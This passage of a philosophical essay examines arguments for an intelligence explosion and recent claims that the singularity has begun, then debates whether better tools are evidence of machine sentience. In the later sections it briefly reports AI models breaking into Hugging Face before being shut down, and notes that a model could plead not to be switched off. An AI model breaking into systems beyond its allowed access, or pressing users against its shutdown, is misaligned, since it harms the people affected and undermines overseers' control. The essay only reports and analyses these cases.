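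Vinge also reports a 1992 workshop at the computer company Thinking Machines, where most participants had little sympathy for such arguments. They generally agreed that minds could exist on something other than biological tissue, but they disagreed widely about how close computer hardware was to matching the brain. Some thought the largest computers of the day were within a factor of a thousand of the human brain. Others suspected that single neurons do far more computing than most people assume, so computers might fall short by a factor of ten billion. Vinge thought that such a large shortfall could also prevent a singularity.

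He is wrong to give Penrose's and Searle's arguments the same role. If Penrose is right, there are things that ordinary computers cannot do, and designing better computers might be one of them. Searle's argument gives no reason to think that design work cannot be automated, because it allows that a computer might do everything an engineer does, including designing better computers, without understanding any of it. Neither argument rules out Vinge's biological route, since improved human brains would still be human brains.

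### Chalmers: from AI to AI+ to AI++

Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis*, uses three special terms. "AI" means artificial intelligence at least equal to an average human's. "AI+" is more intelligent than the most intelligent human. "AI++" is as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. The argument has three premises:

1. There will be AI before long.
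2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.

It follows that there will be AI++ before too long. By "before long" Chalmers means within centuries, and by "soon after" within decades. Each premise holds only "absent defeaters", which are anything that stops intelligent systems from using their ability to create other intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war, a ban, or a lack of interest. In 2010 Chalmers said he would be surprised if human-level AI arrived within thirty years, but he thought it more likely than not before 2100.

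He defends the first premise in two ways. First, the brain appears to be a machine, so people should eventually be able to simulate it closely enough to reproduce its behavior. Second, evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people, who have foresight, should be able to produce it much faster. An opponent could answer that evolution needed enormous luck, or a history too complex for anyone to repeat.

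The move from AI to AI+ depends on what Chalmers calls an extendible method, one that people can easily improve to produce more intelligent systems. Biological reproduction already creates human-level intelligence, but he notes that it is not obviously extendible, because better sex does not produce geniuses. Past a certain point, simulating a brain more accurately would not make it more intelligent either. Machine learning looks more promising, because once a learning algorithm has produced a human-level system, its designers can improve the algorithm or train the system for longer.

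This premise could fail if human intelligence were at or near the highest possible level, or at the highest level that people can create. Chalmers finds both implausible, and it would be a strange coincidence if evolution had stopped at either limit.

The last premise needs the most support. Here Chalmers states an assumption that Good left unspoken, which he calls the proportionality thesis: an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If each machine can design a successor 10% more intelligent than itself, the 49th generation will be more than a hundred times as intelligent as the first designer. If the gains instead halve with each generation, from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on, the machines will keep improving forever but will never be more than about 21% more intelligent than the first designer. Both sequences consist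 of machines that design better machines, so Good's argument alone does not establish which would occur.

To support proportionality, Chalmers compares Alan Turing with an average person. He describes the difference in their design abilities as relatively small, yet Turing designed a computer and the average person would have designed nothing important. This shows that a modest advantage in ability can make a great difference to the result, but not that the advantage grows, or even holds steady, from one generation of machines to the next. Thorstad (2022), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, argues that Chalmers's defense, like that of the philosopher Nick Bostrom, relies on scientifically implausible assumptions about growth. Chalmers regards diminishing returns as perhaps the most serious of the obstacles built into the process, though he thinks an explosion is most likely to be prevented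 by a lack of motivation.

Chalmers separates the intelligence explosion from a "speed explosion", an idea he credits to the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff. If designers need two years of their own thinking time to produce a successor that thinks twice as fast and is 10% more intelligent, the first successor takes two years, the next one year, and the next six months. The infinite series fits into four years, like the bank account whose interest rate doubles with its balance. After ten generations the machines would think about a thousand times as fast as the original designers but would be only 2.6 times as intelligent. Most of the improvement in this example therefore comes from speed, or what Vinge would call weak superhumanity. Chalmers agrees that physics would stop the series before it reached infinity.

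The process could also begin with a system that is less intelligent than people overall but able to improve itself or design better systems. Such a system could in principle lead through AI and AI+ to AI++, though Chalmers is not sure that one is possible. If one is, the feedback loop would start before greater-than-human intelligence existed, and the singularity, as Vinge defines it, would begin partway through the loop.

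### Whether the machine has to feel or understand anything

Chalmers is best known for his work on consciousness, but he leaves it out of this argument. Like Felten, he measures intelligence entirely by behavior. He writes that if a machine's outputs are superintelligent, they will transform the world whether or not the machine is conscious. He does believe that a machine with the same computational structure as a brain would share the important features of its mental life. *The Singularity: A Reply* (Chalmers, 2012) also leaves consciousness out of its definition of a singularity.

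A machine would not need feelings to design a successor, because people could give it that goal just as engineers give a missile its target. In 1962, Good used a similar comparison to answer the argument that a machine without pleasure or pain would have no reason to design anything. He wrote that homing missiles behave as if they were motivated, and added that perhaps machines could feel pleasure and pain after all. In 1965 he treated machine pain as an ethical problem, alongside the question of whether to dismantle an ultraintelligent machine once it became obsolete.

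Understanding is harder to set aside, and Good did not try to. Much of his 1965 paper is about how a machine could handle meaning, which he thought it would need to do to be efficient. Suppose there are a hundred ways to phrase any idea, and a machine stores every phrasing separately. To connect two ideas, it would need 10,000 links between sentences, while a machine that stored meanings would need only one. Good also points out that people can see that "ferry" goes with "fare" even if they have never seen the two words together, because they know that "bus" goes with "fare" and that ferries and buses are both vehicles. A machine that only counted how often words occur together would miss the connection.

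Invention seems to need this ability more than most activities do, because inventors often must work without a close precedent. A machine that only reproduced familiar patterns might design excellent variations on existing chips but get stuck when the next advance required a new principle. An intelligence explosion would need many such advances in a row. If those advances require understanding, a machine without it could look impressive for a few generations and then stall.

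This may well be true, but it does not refute the argument, because the premises concern only the quality of the designs. If a machine keeps producing good designs, the explosion goes ahead whether or not such designs require understanding. If they do require it, the machine has it. The objection can still give us reason to doubt that anyone will build a machine that keeps inventing. That is a question about capability, and engineers could answer it by looking at what the machine designs.

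Good's account of meaning fits this reply. He thought a statement's meaning to a machine is, roughly, the set of tendencies it leaves behind to set off later thoughts. He expected a neural network to learn such meanings through reward and correction, much as a child does. Searle could grant that a machine has all of this and still deny that it understands a word. So the understanding that Searle says is missing might make no difference to performance, unlike the kind that Good thinks a machine needs.

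Evolution produced eyes, wings and human brains without understanding anything, so open-ended invention does not always need an inventor who understands. But evolution took billions of years, and Vinge's comparison suggests that it was slow because variations had to be tested in the real world. A singularity has to be fast, and understanding may be what makes invention fast. Even then, understanding would matter to the argument only through its effect on speed, and a machine that could test millions of designs in simulation might be fast enough without it.

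### Whether intelligence in general can explode

Nick Szabo, a computer scientist and an early designer of digital money, accepts that computers have helped to improve computers since at least the first compilers, the programs that translate code into instructions a machine can carry out. But he objects that explosive growth has occurred only in particular operations, not in intelligence in general. Machines took over arithmetic, then simple logic, then accounting formulas and typesetting, and each went through its own period of exponential or even faster growth. Around 1900, mental arithmetic was a main sign of intelligence. Machines now do quadrillions of sums for every one that a person does, and hardly anyone is troubled by it.

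Szabo doubts that general intelligence exists, even in people. If a machine did have it, he expects specialized machines would easily outcompete it in the market, just as specialized workers and firms do most things better than generalists. He also argues that machines learn well only where they can practice in an accurate simulation. For example, programs that imitate evolution have produced useful electronic circuits, because a computer can simulate a circuit, but they have had much less success with problems that involve more of the real world.

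Chalmers has a version of the argument that relies on only one self-amplifying ability, such as programming, and does not mention general intelligence. Let G(x) be the amount of this ability that a system x has, and G′(x) the highest amount in any system that x can create. The ability is self-amplifying if people can create a system with more of it than they have, and if G′ then rises at least in proportion to G. For example, if people score 100 and can build a system that scores 110, that system can build one that scores at least 121. Other abilities, such as scientific reasoning, will rise too if they are sufficiently correlated with programming.

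This weakens Szabo's historical examples. Typesetting improved enormously without any explosion because a machine that sets type better is no better at designing typesetting machines. To refute Chalmers, Szabo would have to show that the ability to design machines cannot amplify itself, or that an explosion in design ability would not bring most other abilities along with it. The second is a real possibility. Chalmers calls the strength of the correlation between design ability and other abilities an open question, and notes that abilities that go together in people need not go together in machines.

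Szabo's forecast about specialization has not held up. General-purpose AI models now do frontier mathematics, write software and answer everyday questions, and buyers have not switched from them to a collection of narrow programs. This shows that one system can become highly capable in many fields at once, which Szabo's picture of separate operations gave little reason to expect. It does not prove that intelligence is a single quantity, because the models' abilities are still uneven.

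His point about simulation has held up better. A computer can check every step of a formal proof and run a new program against tests, so checking a machine's work in mathematics and software is quick and cheap. A new drug or a new kind of chip factory has to be tested in the physical world, which takes longer. Much of the work of designing better AI is mathematics and programming, where general-purpose models are already strong, but a new training method still has to be tested on real computers, and a large trial can be slow and expensive.

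## Third view: people working with machines have already started it

Some people think that humans and their machines have already started the singularity together. Good and Vinge expected the decisive change to come when something more intelligent than people took over design. On this third view, no machine has to be more intelligent than its designers. People with good tools only have to keep making better ones, faster and faster. The idea goes back to two American computing pioneers, J. C. R. Licklider and Douglas Engelbart, who worked out in the early 1960s what people and computers might achieve together.

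### Licklider's partnership

In the spring and summer of 1957, the psychologist Licklider tried to keep track of what he did during the hours he regarded as work. *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (Licklider, 1960) reports that about 85% of his "thinking" time went into getting ready to think. He spent hours plotting graphs, or telling an assistant how to plot them, and saw the answer as soon as the graphs were finished. Another time, he wanted to compare six experiments on how well people understand speech against background noise. No two experimenters had used the same measure of noise, so he spent several hours making the results comparable, and then needed only a few seconds to learn what he wanted to know. He also noticed, with some embarrassment, that he often chose what to work on by how much clerical labor it would take.

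Licklider studied only himself, and he admitted that the sample was inadequate. But the result suggests how much a computer could contribute without doing any of the thinking. If a machine had done all the preparation instantly, Licklider would have worked nearly seven times as fast, because only 15% of the work would have been left. To speed him up any further, the machine would have had to help with the thinking itself.

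Licklider proposed a close partnership between people and computers, like the one between the fig tree and the insect that pollinates it. The tree needs the insect to reproduce and is the insect's only source of food. People would set the goals, suggest hypotheses, judge the results and deal with rare situations that nobody planned for. The computer would turn each hypothesis into a model, test it against data and display the results. For this to work, the computer has to respond quickly. Licklider imagines a commander who formulates a problem today, spends tomorrow with a programmer, and gets the answer next week, after the battle is over, even though the computer needs only 47 seconds to calculate it.

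Licklider was willing to concede that machines would eventually do most thinking better than people, but he expected a fairly long interim in which the main intellectual advances came from both working together. A study group advising the Air Force had estimated that machines alone would not do much thinking of military significance before 1980. That left about five years to develop the partnership and fifteen to use it. Licklider added that the fifteen "may be 10 or 500", but that those years should be the most creative in human history. People who say the singularity has already started in effect place its beginning in this interim.

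### Engelbart's bootstrapping

What exactly becomes more capable when a person gets a better tool? Engelbart (1962), in *Augmenting Human Intellect*, answers that it is a whole system, made up of a trained person together with three kinds of aid:

- Artifacts are physical objects, from pencils to computers.
- Language includes the concepts people think with, as well as the symbols they use for them.
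- Methodology covers the procedures and strategies by which people organize their work.

Training enables the person to use all three well. Engelbart calls the combination the H-LAM/T system, for a human using language, artifacts and methodology in which he is trained.

To show how the parts affect one another, he describes an imaginary writing machine with a pen-like reader attached. When the writer passes the reader over a line of text, the machine types a copy. At first this only saves retyping. But because drafts are now easy to rearrange, the writer can put thoughts down in any order and sort them later. This makes more complicated arguments and more elaborate files practical, which in turn makes new working methods possible. The new artifact has changed the methodology, and the writer may now want further artifacts to suit it.

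During the study, people joked that Engelbart was looking for an "intelligence amplifier", a term he credited to the British cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby. He resisted the term at first because he was not trying to make people more intelligent. He later accepted it on the understanding that the whole system becomes more intelligent while the person's native intelligence stays the same. In this sense, he wrote, "artificial intelligence" had been developing for centuries.

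Engelbart proposed that a research group improve the tools it uses to improve tools, a plan that became known as bootstrapping. He recommended starting with computer programmers, partly because it is easy to check whether a program works, but more importantly because the researchers would have to write programs themselves. Four to six researchers would build simple aids for writing and changing programs, then use these to build the next set more quickly. Later, a second group would turn the results into systems for the outside world while work on the research tools continued.

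He wanted the early tools to be quick and rough, like scaffolding, because even a crude aid would speed up everything that followed. If the plan was working, he said, the researchers should become noticeably quicker at writing a program to a given specification or finding the flaws in someone else's. If no gains were obvious after a year or so, they should bring in more careful scientific methods.

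Four decades later, in the talk *Improving Our Ability to Improve*, Engelbart (2003) separated three levels of activity. At a car company, for example, A activity would be building cars, B activity would be improving the assembly line, and C activity would be finding better ways to improve assembly lines. Engelbart says that returns from B activity eventually fall off, and that C activity can raise them again, for a kind of compound return. If B activity made the factory 10% more productive every year, its output would grow exponentially. If C activity also raised that 10% a little each year, output would grow faster than exponentially.

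By 2003 interactive computers were widespread, but Engelbart thought their main benefit, groups of people solving very hard problems together, had yet to come. Disaster-response organizations, for example, had computers and the internet but still struggled to share information across their systems. He blamed companies that kept improving products their customers already understood, and designers who valued ease of use too highly. A tricycle is easier to ride than a bicycle, but nobody who has learned to ride a bicycle would go back. His disappointment shows that tools can improve and spread for decades without setting off the loop their inventor had in mind.

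### The argument and the definition it needs

The case for a singularity already under way can be set out in four steps:

1. People with better tools and methods make still better tools.
2. The new tools make people more capable again.
3. This loop is now running.
4. Therefore the singularity is under way.

The first two steps are hard to dispute. Chip designers have worked this way for decades, and people who used stone tools to make other stone tools did so too, more slowly. But a loop that has been running since the Stone Age is not evidence that anything special began in 2026. The third view therefore depends on a stronger claim, that each round of improvement now brings larger gains than the last, or brings them sooner.

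Even then, the conclusion depends on what "singularity" means. It follows under the accelerating-change definition if the acceleration is great enough to transform human life. For it to follow under the intelligence-based definition, a person and a machine working together must count as a greater-than-human intelligence. One of Vinge's routes to the singularity allows for this, and Engelbart's H-LAM/T system seems to qualify, since he says it shows more intelligence than an unaided person could.

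Engelbart's standard is too easy to meet. Someone with pencil and paper can do long division that few people can do in their heads, so every literate society would already contain superhuman intelligences. A stricter test would compare people working with today's machines to people using the best tools of the past, but engineers in almost every generation since the industrial revolution would have passed it. The argument therefore works best with the accelerating-change definition, which depends on how fast the partnership between people and machines improves.

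### Altman and Musk

Altman (2025), in *The Gentle Singularity*, wrote that humanity was "past the event horizon" and that "the takeoff has started". Kahn (2025), in *Past the event horizon?*, defined this event horizon as the point at which AI begins to improve itself. Altman's own claim was more careful. In a passage quoted by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, he said existing tools would help people find scientific insights and build better AI. He granted that this differs from an AI rewriting its own code without human help, and called it "a larval version of recursive self-improvement".

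Altman describes two other loops. In the first, AI makes money, which pays for more data centers, which run more powerful AI. In the second, robots may one day mine the materials and run the factories needed to build more robots, chip plants and data centers. The robot loop was hypothetical in 2025, because people would first have to build perhaps a million humanoid robots in the ordinary way. *Sam Altman's 'gentle singularity' message to an anxious public* interprets the forecast as depending on several such loops working at once.

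His claim is mainly about the pace of change and does not depend on machines having minds, though he supports it partly by saying that AI systems are already smarter than people in many ways. He also expects the change to feel manageable to those living through it, because "the singularity happens bit by bit" (quoted in TechRadar's *We are past the event horizon*).

Altman cited scientists' reports of being two or three times more productive than before AI as evidence that people were already benefiting. Hanson asked why, then, their wages had not doubled or tripled. Mowshowitz put the question to one of OpenAI's models and relayed its answer that contracts adjust slowly and workers do not receive the full value of what they produce. That explains why wages might lag, but it does not confirm the scientists' reports. Even if the reports are accurate, a two- or threefold gain is less than Licklider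 could have had from shedding his clerical work, and it might be a single jump rather than a sign of acceleration.

In July 2026 Altman went further and said in a podcast interview that "we are now, like, in the singularity". He recalled that a decade earlier he and his colleagues had talked about superintelligent AI over lunch without expecting to see it themselves. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports the remark as a claim that AI had reached the threshold of surpassing humans, which would make it a claim about capability. By December Altman was saying only that the singularity was near. He may have changed his mind, or he may have been using the word in more than one sense.

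Musk said in January 2026 that "we have entered the singularity", as Kahn reports. In July he said much the same on X, replying to a post about recent AI advances, including the break-in at Hugging Face. The context suggests he was thinking of what machines can do. He didn't define the term or say what would count as evidence in either remark, so there is little to test.

### The Stripe letter

Stripe's founders gave a much more specific date. In April, Patrick Collison said on stage that the company had opened its event the day before by proclaiming "day 119 of the singularity" (Stripe, *A conversation with Daniel Gross and Nat Friedman*). A speaker in Stripe's *Opening remarks and product keynote* was more cautious, seeing a "reasonable chance" that people will look back on the first quarter of 2026 as the first quarter of the singularity.

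By August, the claims were no longer cautious. Stripe (2026) told its investors that "we decided that January 1st marked the beginning of the singularity" and that it had been operating on that basis. Its leaders admitted that the term was fuzzy, but said they had seen a large change in long-run trends, such as a huge increase in the rate at which people were starting companies. This is a claim about the pace of economic change, not about machine minds, and it requires only that machines be capable enough to have caused these trends.

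Stripe gave most of those figures to Kahn. The number of companies incorporated through Atlas, its service for forming Delaware corporations, more than doubled. Sign-ups to Stripe rose 50% in a year, the biggest jump it had ever recorded. The median new customer of 2026 earned 50% more revenue than the median new customer of 2025 had at the same stage.

These striking numbers describe Stripe's customers, who are not typical. Stripe says that innovative businesses are more likely to choose it. Atlas now accounts for just over a quarter of Delaware incorporations. If Atlas's incorporations doubled to reach that share while others held steady, the Delaware total would have risen by only about one-seventh, and by less if some founders switched to Atlas from another service. National growth is similarly modest. Kahn cites a Nasdaq Economic Institute analysis of Census Bureau data, which found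 that formation of one-person firms had risen 20% since 2025 while that of larger firms had stayed roughly flat.

The bigger problem is that more businesses do not amount to a feedback loop in technology. One of the new customers Stripe gives as an example makes landscape management systems for gardeners. Such a company may be useful and profitable, but it does not help anyone build better AI. Stripe's defenders could point to Altman's economic loop, in which new firms pay for AI services and the money pays for better models. They could also say that the rise in one-person firms is what we should expect from augmented intelligence, since one person can do work that used to need several. The institute does attribute the rise to AI agents that let people run a company alone.

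Both replies are partly convincing, but they show only part of the loop. Someone would also have to show that the extra revenue produces better AI, and that the better AI produces a larger or faster rise in new firms than the previous AI did.

The same letter has another figure that is closer to the technology, about OpenRouter, a company that directs developers' requests to different AI models. *Stripe says "the singularity" has begun* (Primack and Lawler, 2026) reports that Stripe was buying the company for more than $8 billion. The amount of text passing through OpenRouter had grown 9% a week since the start of the year, doubling about every eight weeks. This is very fast, but growth at a constant 9% is only exponential, and it measures how much people use AI rather than how quickly AI improves.

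The long-term growth that Stripe's leaders hope for does not require a singularity either. They invite investors to imagine a world economy of a quadrillion dollars, about ten times its present size. If output kept doubling every 15 years, the rate Hanson found for the industrial era, the economy would reach that size in about 50 years.

### Clark's lecture and Hassabis's foothills

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, made the fullest case for this view in a lecture at the International Monetary Fund's meeting in Bangkok on October 17, 2026. He told an audience of economists, bankers and policymakers, "The singularity is here" (Clark, 2026, *Import AI 477*). He described the singularity as a time when AI speeds up science and technology so much that people find it hard to keep up, and said that convincing evidence of its beginning had appeared that year.

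Clark's main evidence came from four fields. In software, he said, AI systems had become more capable and efficient than the vast majority of engineers, and Anthropic's researchers were producing almost ten times as much code as in the company's first four years. In mathematics, people had used AI to work on famous problems, including the Navier–Stokes problem about how fluids move, and in many cases the AI had supplied core insights. Biologists had used AI to design viruses from scratch. AI systems could also increasingly operate laboratory equipment by themselves, which might speed up experiments on batteries and other materials.

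His conclusion is about the pace of change, but most of this evidence is about capability. It shows that AI can do many kinds of scientific work, which makes faster progress likely but doesn't measure it. The figure for code comes closest to measuring the loop, since Anthropic uses its code to build AI. But ten times as much code does not mean ten times as much progress, because a program can be long and bad. Engelbart's old test, which measures how quickly a team can produce a working program to a given specification, would be more informative.

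Clark also quotes Vinge's definition, in which greater-than-human intelligence drives progress, a stricter standard than Clark's own. A system that outperforms most software engineers may not outperform the best ones, and in several of Clark's examples people chose the problem and used AI to work on it. His evidence fits Licklider's partnership better than Vinge's singularity.

Mathematics gives the clearest example of people struggling to keep up. In October, OpenAI posted 722 papers that an unreleased model had written on more than 370 open problems. Kahn reports that mathematicians may need months or even years to work through and understand the proofs. By Clark's definition, that field at least may have reached the singularity. But it forms part of a feedback loop only if someone can use the new mathematics to build better AI.

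Demis Hassabis, the chairman of Google DeepMind, made the most cautious of the recent statements when he said that humanity was "in the foothills of the singularity". He might mean that the singularity has begun in a small way, since foothills are part of a mountain range, or that it is still to come, since a climber in the foothills has nearly all of the climb ahead. It is also unclear whether height in the metaphor stands for the pace of change or for the capability of machines.

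### Whether to believe the speakers

Almost everyone who has made these announcements has a financial interest in AI. Altman, Musk, Clark and Hassabis all help to run companies that develop it. Stripe, which processes payments for 88% of Forbes's top 50 AI companies, declared the singularity in the letter that explained its largest acquisition, an AI business. Ars Technica's *What the heck is wrong with our AI overlords?* (2026) complains that many of Altman's statements sound more like sales pitches than careful thought about the future. *The silicon god delusion*, a response to the Stripe letter, objects to vague ideas stated with complete certainty.

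AI companies' claims of acceleration may be true even though the companies have an interest in them. People inside these companies see new systems months before anyone else does, so they would probably be among the first to notice a real acceleration. Clark describes himself as both a narrator of AI progress and one of the people causing it, and he warned his audience of "potentially great peril" as well as wealth. It is sensible to give little weight to the announcements and more to evidence that outsiders can check. For example, a mathematician can check a proof whatever OpenAI hopes to gain from it, while nobody outside Anthropic can easily tell how much of its additional code was worth writing.

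Stripe's leaders may also have meant less than their critics assumed. They wrote that they had "decided" when the singularity began, which sounds more like a planning assumption than a discovery. A company can reasonably plan for rapid change without proof that it will continue. But a decision about how to run Stripe is poor evidence that the singularity has begun.

### Why a beginning is hard to refute

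The claim that the singularity has only just begun is compatible with almost any observation. Dramatic changes in daily life would fit the claim, but so would no change, because the process could still be at an early stage. Altman writes that people in the 2030s may still love their families, play games and swim in lakes. Mowshowitz points out that people in 1000 BCE did the same, so almost any amount of change could count as gentle by this standard.

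Supporters can answer that real transitions also look unremarkable at first, and that Hanson needed thousands of years of data to identify the transition to farming. This is a good reason not to dismiss the claim, but it is also a reason to doubt anyone who announces a date. Stripe had less than eight months of figures when it wrote its letter, too little to distinguish a new era of growth from an ordinary boom.

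Some predictions can be tested sooner. In June 2025 Altman wrote that systems able to produce novel insights would probably arrive in 2026, and that robots able to do real-world tasks might arrive in 2027. The mathematical results of 2026 bear out the first prediction. But that prediction was about capability, and a forecaster who expected AI to improve at a steady exponential rate could have made it too. To test the loop, a forecaster would have to state in advance how much faster the next improvement should come, and how slow it would have to be for the claim to fail.

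Brian Jackson's test, which requires an AI to set its own goals and sustain itself, is easier to apply. The models that broke into Hugging Face failed it, and OpenAI could still shut them down, as Quiroz-Gutierrez reports. But Jackson is testing for an independent machine and Altman is not, so we can't use the incident to tell which of them is right. Jackson thinks it matters more whether AI systems continue to follow human intentions, and that question is equally pressing whether or not anyone uses the word "singularity".

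### Ito's extended intelligence

Joi Ito, a former director of the MIT Media Lab, accepts nearly everything that Licklider and Engelbart said but rejects talk of a singularity in what he calls a manifesto against the singularity movement. The manifesto grew out of a discussion of *The Human Use of Human Beings* by Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. Ito's *Forget about artificial intelligence, extended intelligence is the future* proposes replacing the idea of artificial intelligence with "extended intelligence", which treats people and machines as parts of one system instead of as rivals.

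Ito describes the singularity as a religion, created mostly by people who have used computers to solve problems that once seemed impossibly complex. Computation has brought them wealth and power, and it seems like something they can know and control. He suggests that this success has led them to expect exponential growth in AI to make everything people have done insignificant.

This is an explanation of why some people believe in the singularity, and it could be correct even if their belief is too. It applies better to some believers than to others. Ito criticizes the idea that AI will overtake and displace people, whereas Altman's essay and the Stripe letter describe people doing more with AI's help. Stripe says it wants AI to enhance human agency, an aim Ito could probably share.

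Still, his suspicion of people who generalize from their own success with computers is useful here. The most impressive evidence that the singularity has begun comes from programming and mathematics, where computers can check the work with little effort. Someone who spends all day in those fields could easily overestimate how fast everything else is changing.

Mowshowitz criticizes the idea of a lasting partnership by pointing to chess, where people working with machines could beat machines alone for only a brief period, after which the people no longer added anything. If the same happens in science, extended intelligence will be a temporary stage, as Licklider expected. People could still have started the singularity during that stage, even if machines later finished it without them.

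## Fourth view: better tools are no evidence of machine sentience

Machines that carried on without people would not have to feel anything. A pocket calculator does sums faster than any mathematician, and hardly anyone worries about hurting it. The fourth view takes the same attitude to much more capable machines:

1. People judge a tool by what it does.
2. Sentience is a matter of what something feels.
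3. No accepted theory explains how to get from what a machine does to what, if anything, it feels.
4. Therefore, better tools are no evidence of machine sentience.

In *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, the neuroscientist Anil Seth draws the same distinction between intelligence and consciousness. An ant that learns its way home across a desert arguably behaves intelligently, whether or not it feels anything. Seth prefers the word "consciousness" because some researchers use "sentience" to mean only responsiveness. Here both words mean felt experience.

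The argument is persuasive mostly because of its premise about theories, which is hard to deny. Researchers have many theories of consciousness but do not agree on the minimum a system needs to be conscious.

### No evidence, or only poor evidence

The conclusion has a strong and a weak version. The strong version is that progress in tools is no evidence of sentience at all, and the weak version is that it is poor evidence. Probability theory makes the difference precise. Let S be the hypothesis that a machine is sentient, and E the observation that it does some task well. Then:

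odds of S after seeing E = odds of S before × (probability of E if S is true ÷ probability of E if S is false)

Suppose someone initially gives a 1% chance that a machine is sentient. If a sentient machine would be ten times as likely as a non-sentient one to perform this well, the chance rises to about 9%. If it would be only 1.1 times as likely, the chance rises to 1.1%. Under the strong version of this view, the two are equally likely to perform this well, so the chance stays at 1%.

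It is very plausible that a faster chip is no evidence of machine sentience. The multiplier that OpenAI's models redesigned still does the same multiplication, only faster. There is no reason to expect such a speedup more from a machine that feels than from one that doesn't.

New abilities are harder to dismiss. If a machine begins to make long-term plans and correct its own mistakes, we can know that this is no evidence of sentience at all only if we know that feeling neither helps produce such abilities nor tends to accompany them. That would take a theory of how behavior relates to feeling, and according to the argument, we have no such theory. The argument alone therefore supports only the weak version. The strong version requires a separate reason to think that computers cannot feel.

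### Searle's Chinese room

Searle thinks he has such an argument, though his best-known one is about understanding. *Minds, brains, and programs* (Searle, 1980) responds to a program from Yale that answered questions about short stories. In one kind of story, a man orders a hamburger, finds it burned to a crisp and storms out without paying. Most people would say he didn't eat it, although this isn't stated in the story. The program could also give such answers, and some researchers said it literally understood the stories.

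Searle, who knows no Chinese, imagines sitting in a locked room with a pile of Chinese writing and a set of rules in English for matching Chinese symbols by their shapes. People outside pass in more symbols, and he follows the rules and passes symbols back. Unknown to him, he is receiving questions about a story, and his answers are as good as a native speaker's, yet he does not understand a word. He is doing everything a computer would do when it runs the program, so running the program cannot be enough for understanding.

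People say that an automatic door "knows" when to open. Searle explains that we naturally describe tools in terms that apply to ourselves because "our tools are extensions of our purposes". He thinks the Yale program understood stories only in the sense that the door understands its instructions. In his view, it had no understanding at all, rather than a partial understanding like his own of German.

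A common answer, known as the systems reply, is that the man is only one part of a larger system. The whole system, including the rules and the scratch paper, might understand Chinese even if he does not. Searle responds that the man could memorize the rules, do all the work in his head and leave the room. He would then contain the entire system and still not understand Chinese. Defenders can say that there are now two systems in one head, and that the man has no access to what the Chinese one understands. Searle objects that their only reason for believing in this second system is that the answers are right, and whether right answers are enough to show understanding is the question at issue.

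That objection is fair, but it does not prove that the second system understands nothing. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument*, Searle meant to show conclusively that digital computers can never understand language or think. The example shows only that good answers do not guarantee understanding.

The Chinese room thought experiment shows even less about sentience. The man in the room is conscious, and may well be bored and hungry, even though he understands no Chinese. The story therefore cannot by itself show that a machine feels nothing.

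Searle makes the case about feeling more directly in his 1999 review of an earlier Kurzweil book, in The New York Review of Books. He compares a computer simulation of the brain to a simulation of the stomach. Nobody expects a perfect model of digestion to digest a pizza, and he thinks it is just as wrong to expect a model of a conscious brain to be conscious. Kurzweil had predicted that machines would claim to be conscious and that people would believe them, and Searle replies that he can already program his computer to print "I am conscious".

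In the same review, Searle accepts for the sake of argument everything Kurzweil says about the growth of computing power. He even allows that a chess computer is in one sense more intelligent than the world champion, because it gets better results. But he denies that any of this matters to consciousness: "Increased computer power by itself moves us not one bit closer". This is the strong form of the fourth view, and it is compatible with any amount of technological acceleration.

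Searle does not claim that only neurons can produce consciousness. He says the brain is a biological machine, and that an artificial machine with the same causal powers would be conscious too. But he also says that we have very little idea how the brain produces consciousness. If so, it is hard to be as confident as he is that nothing a computer does could have the same effect. Searle answers that he cannot prove his chair is unconscious either. But a computer that holds a conversation shares at least one ability with conscious beings that a chair lacks.

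### Block's lookup machine

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block described a machine that could hold a sensible conversation without any intelligence of its own. Its programmers list every possible conversation, up to an hour long, in which at least one side always says something sensible. The list is finite because English has a finite number of words and people type at a limited speed. When a user types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types the next line. When the user replies, it does the same with all three lines, and so on.

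If the programmers gave the machine all the answers that Block's Aunt Bertha would give, it would chat like her for an hour, but Block says it "has the intelligence of a toaster". When it makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of the pun. Block compares the machine to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other, so his brilliant moves are theirs.

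Nobody could build this machine. If a user could choose from just 1,000 sentences at each of 50 turns, there would be 10¹⁵⁰ possible conversations, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Block needs the machine to be possible only in principle, because he is challenging the idea that intelligence is simply the capacity to respond sensibly. *Behaviorism and psychologism* disputes his argument, holding that what matters is the machine's linguistic behavior, not its internal processes. One apparent difference between the machine and an intelligent person is that the machine could not discuss this morning's news, but Block replies that an intelligent castaway could not discuss it either.

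Unlike Block's machine, today's language models compose answers that nobody wrote in advance, and Block says that a machine with general methods of learning and problem solving could have an intelligence of its own. His example therefore gives no reason to deny that current AI is intelligent, but it does show that identical behavior can come from very different processes.

That lesson matters even more for sentience, because behavior is weaker evidence of pain than of intelligence. Block points out that we can easily imagine an actor who perfectly pretends to be in pain. It is much harder to imagine someone who perfectly pretends to be intelligent without being so, and Block had to invent a fantastical machine to do it.

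### Why a model can sound as if it feels

Machines gave a convincing impression of an inner life long before they were very capable. In the 1960s the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum wrote ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychiatrist by looking for key words. If someone mentioned their father, it might ask what else came to mind when they thought of him. Block reports that a version of the program took only about two hundred lines of code, yet Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so she could talk to it in private.

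Developers train a modern language model to predict the next word in an enormous amount of human writing, in which people constantly describe toothache, grief and the fear of death. Learning to predict these passages well makes the model good at producing them. A model that feels nothing could easily beg a user not to switch it off, because people write this way, including novelists who invent sentient robots. Such a plea may be almost as likely without sentience as with it, which makes it very poor evidence.

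A model's statement that it has feelings, or that it has none, is weak evidence either way. Developers can train a model to say either one without changing whether it has any feelings.

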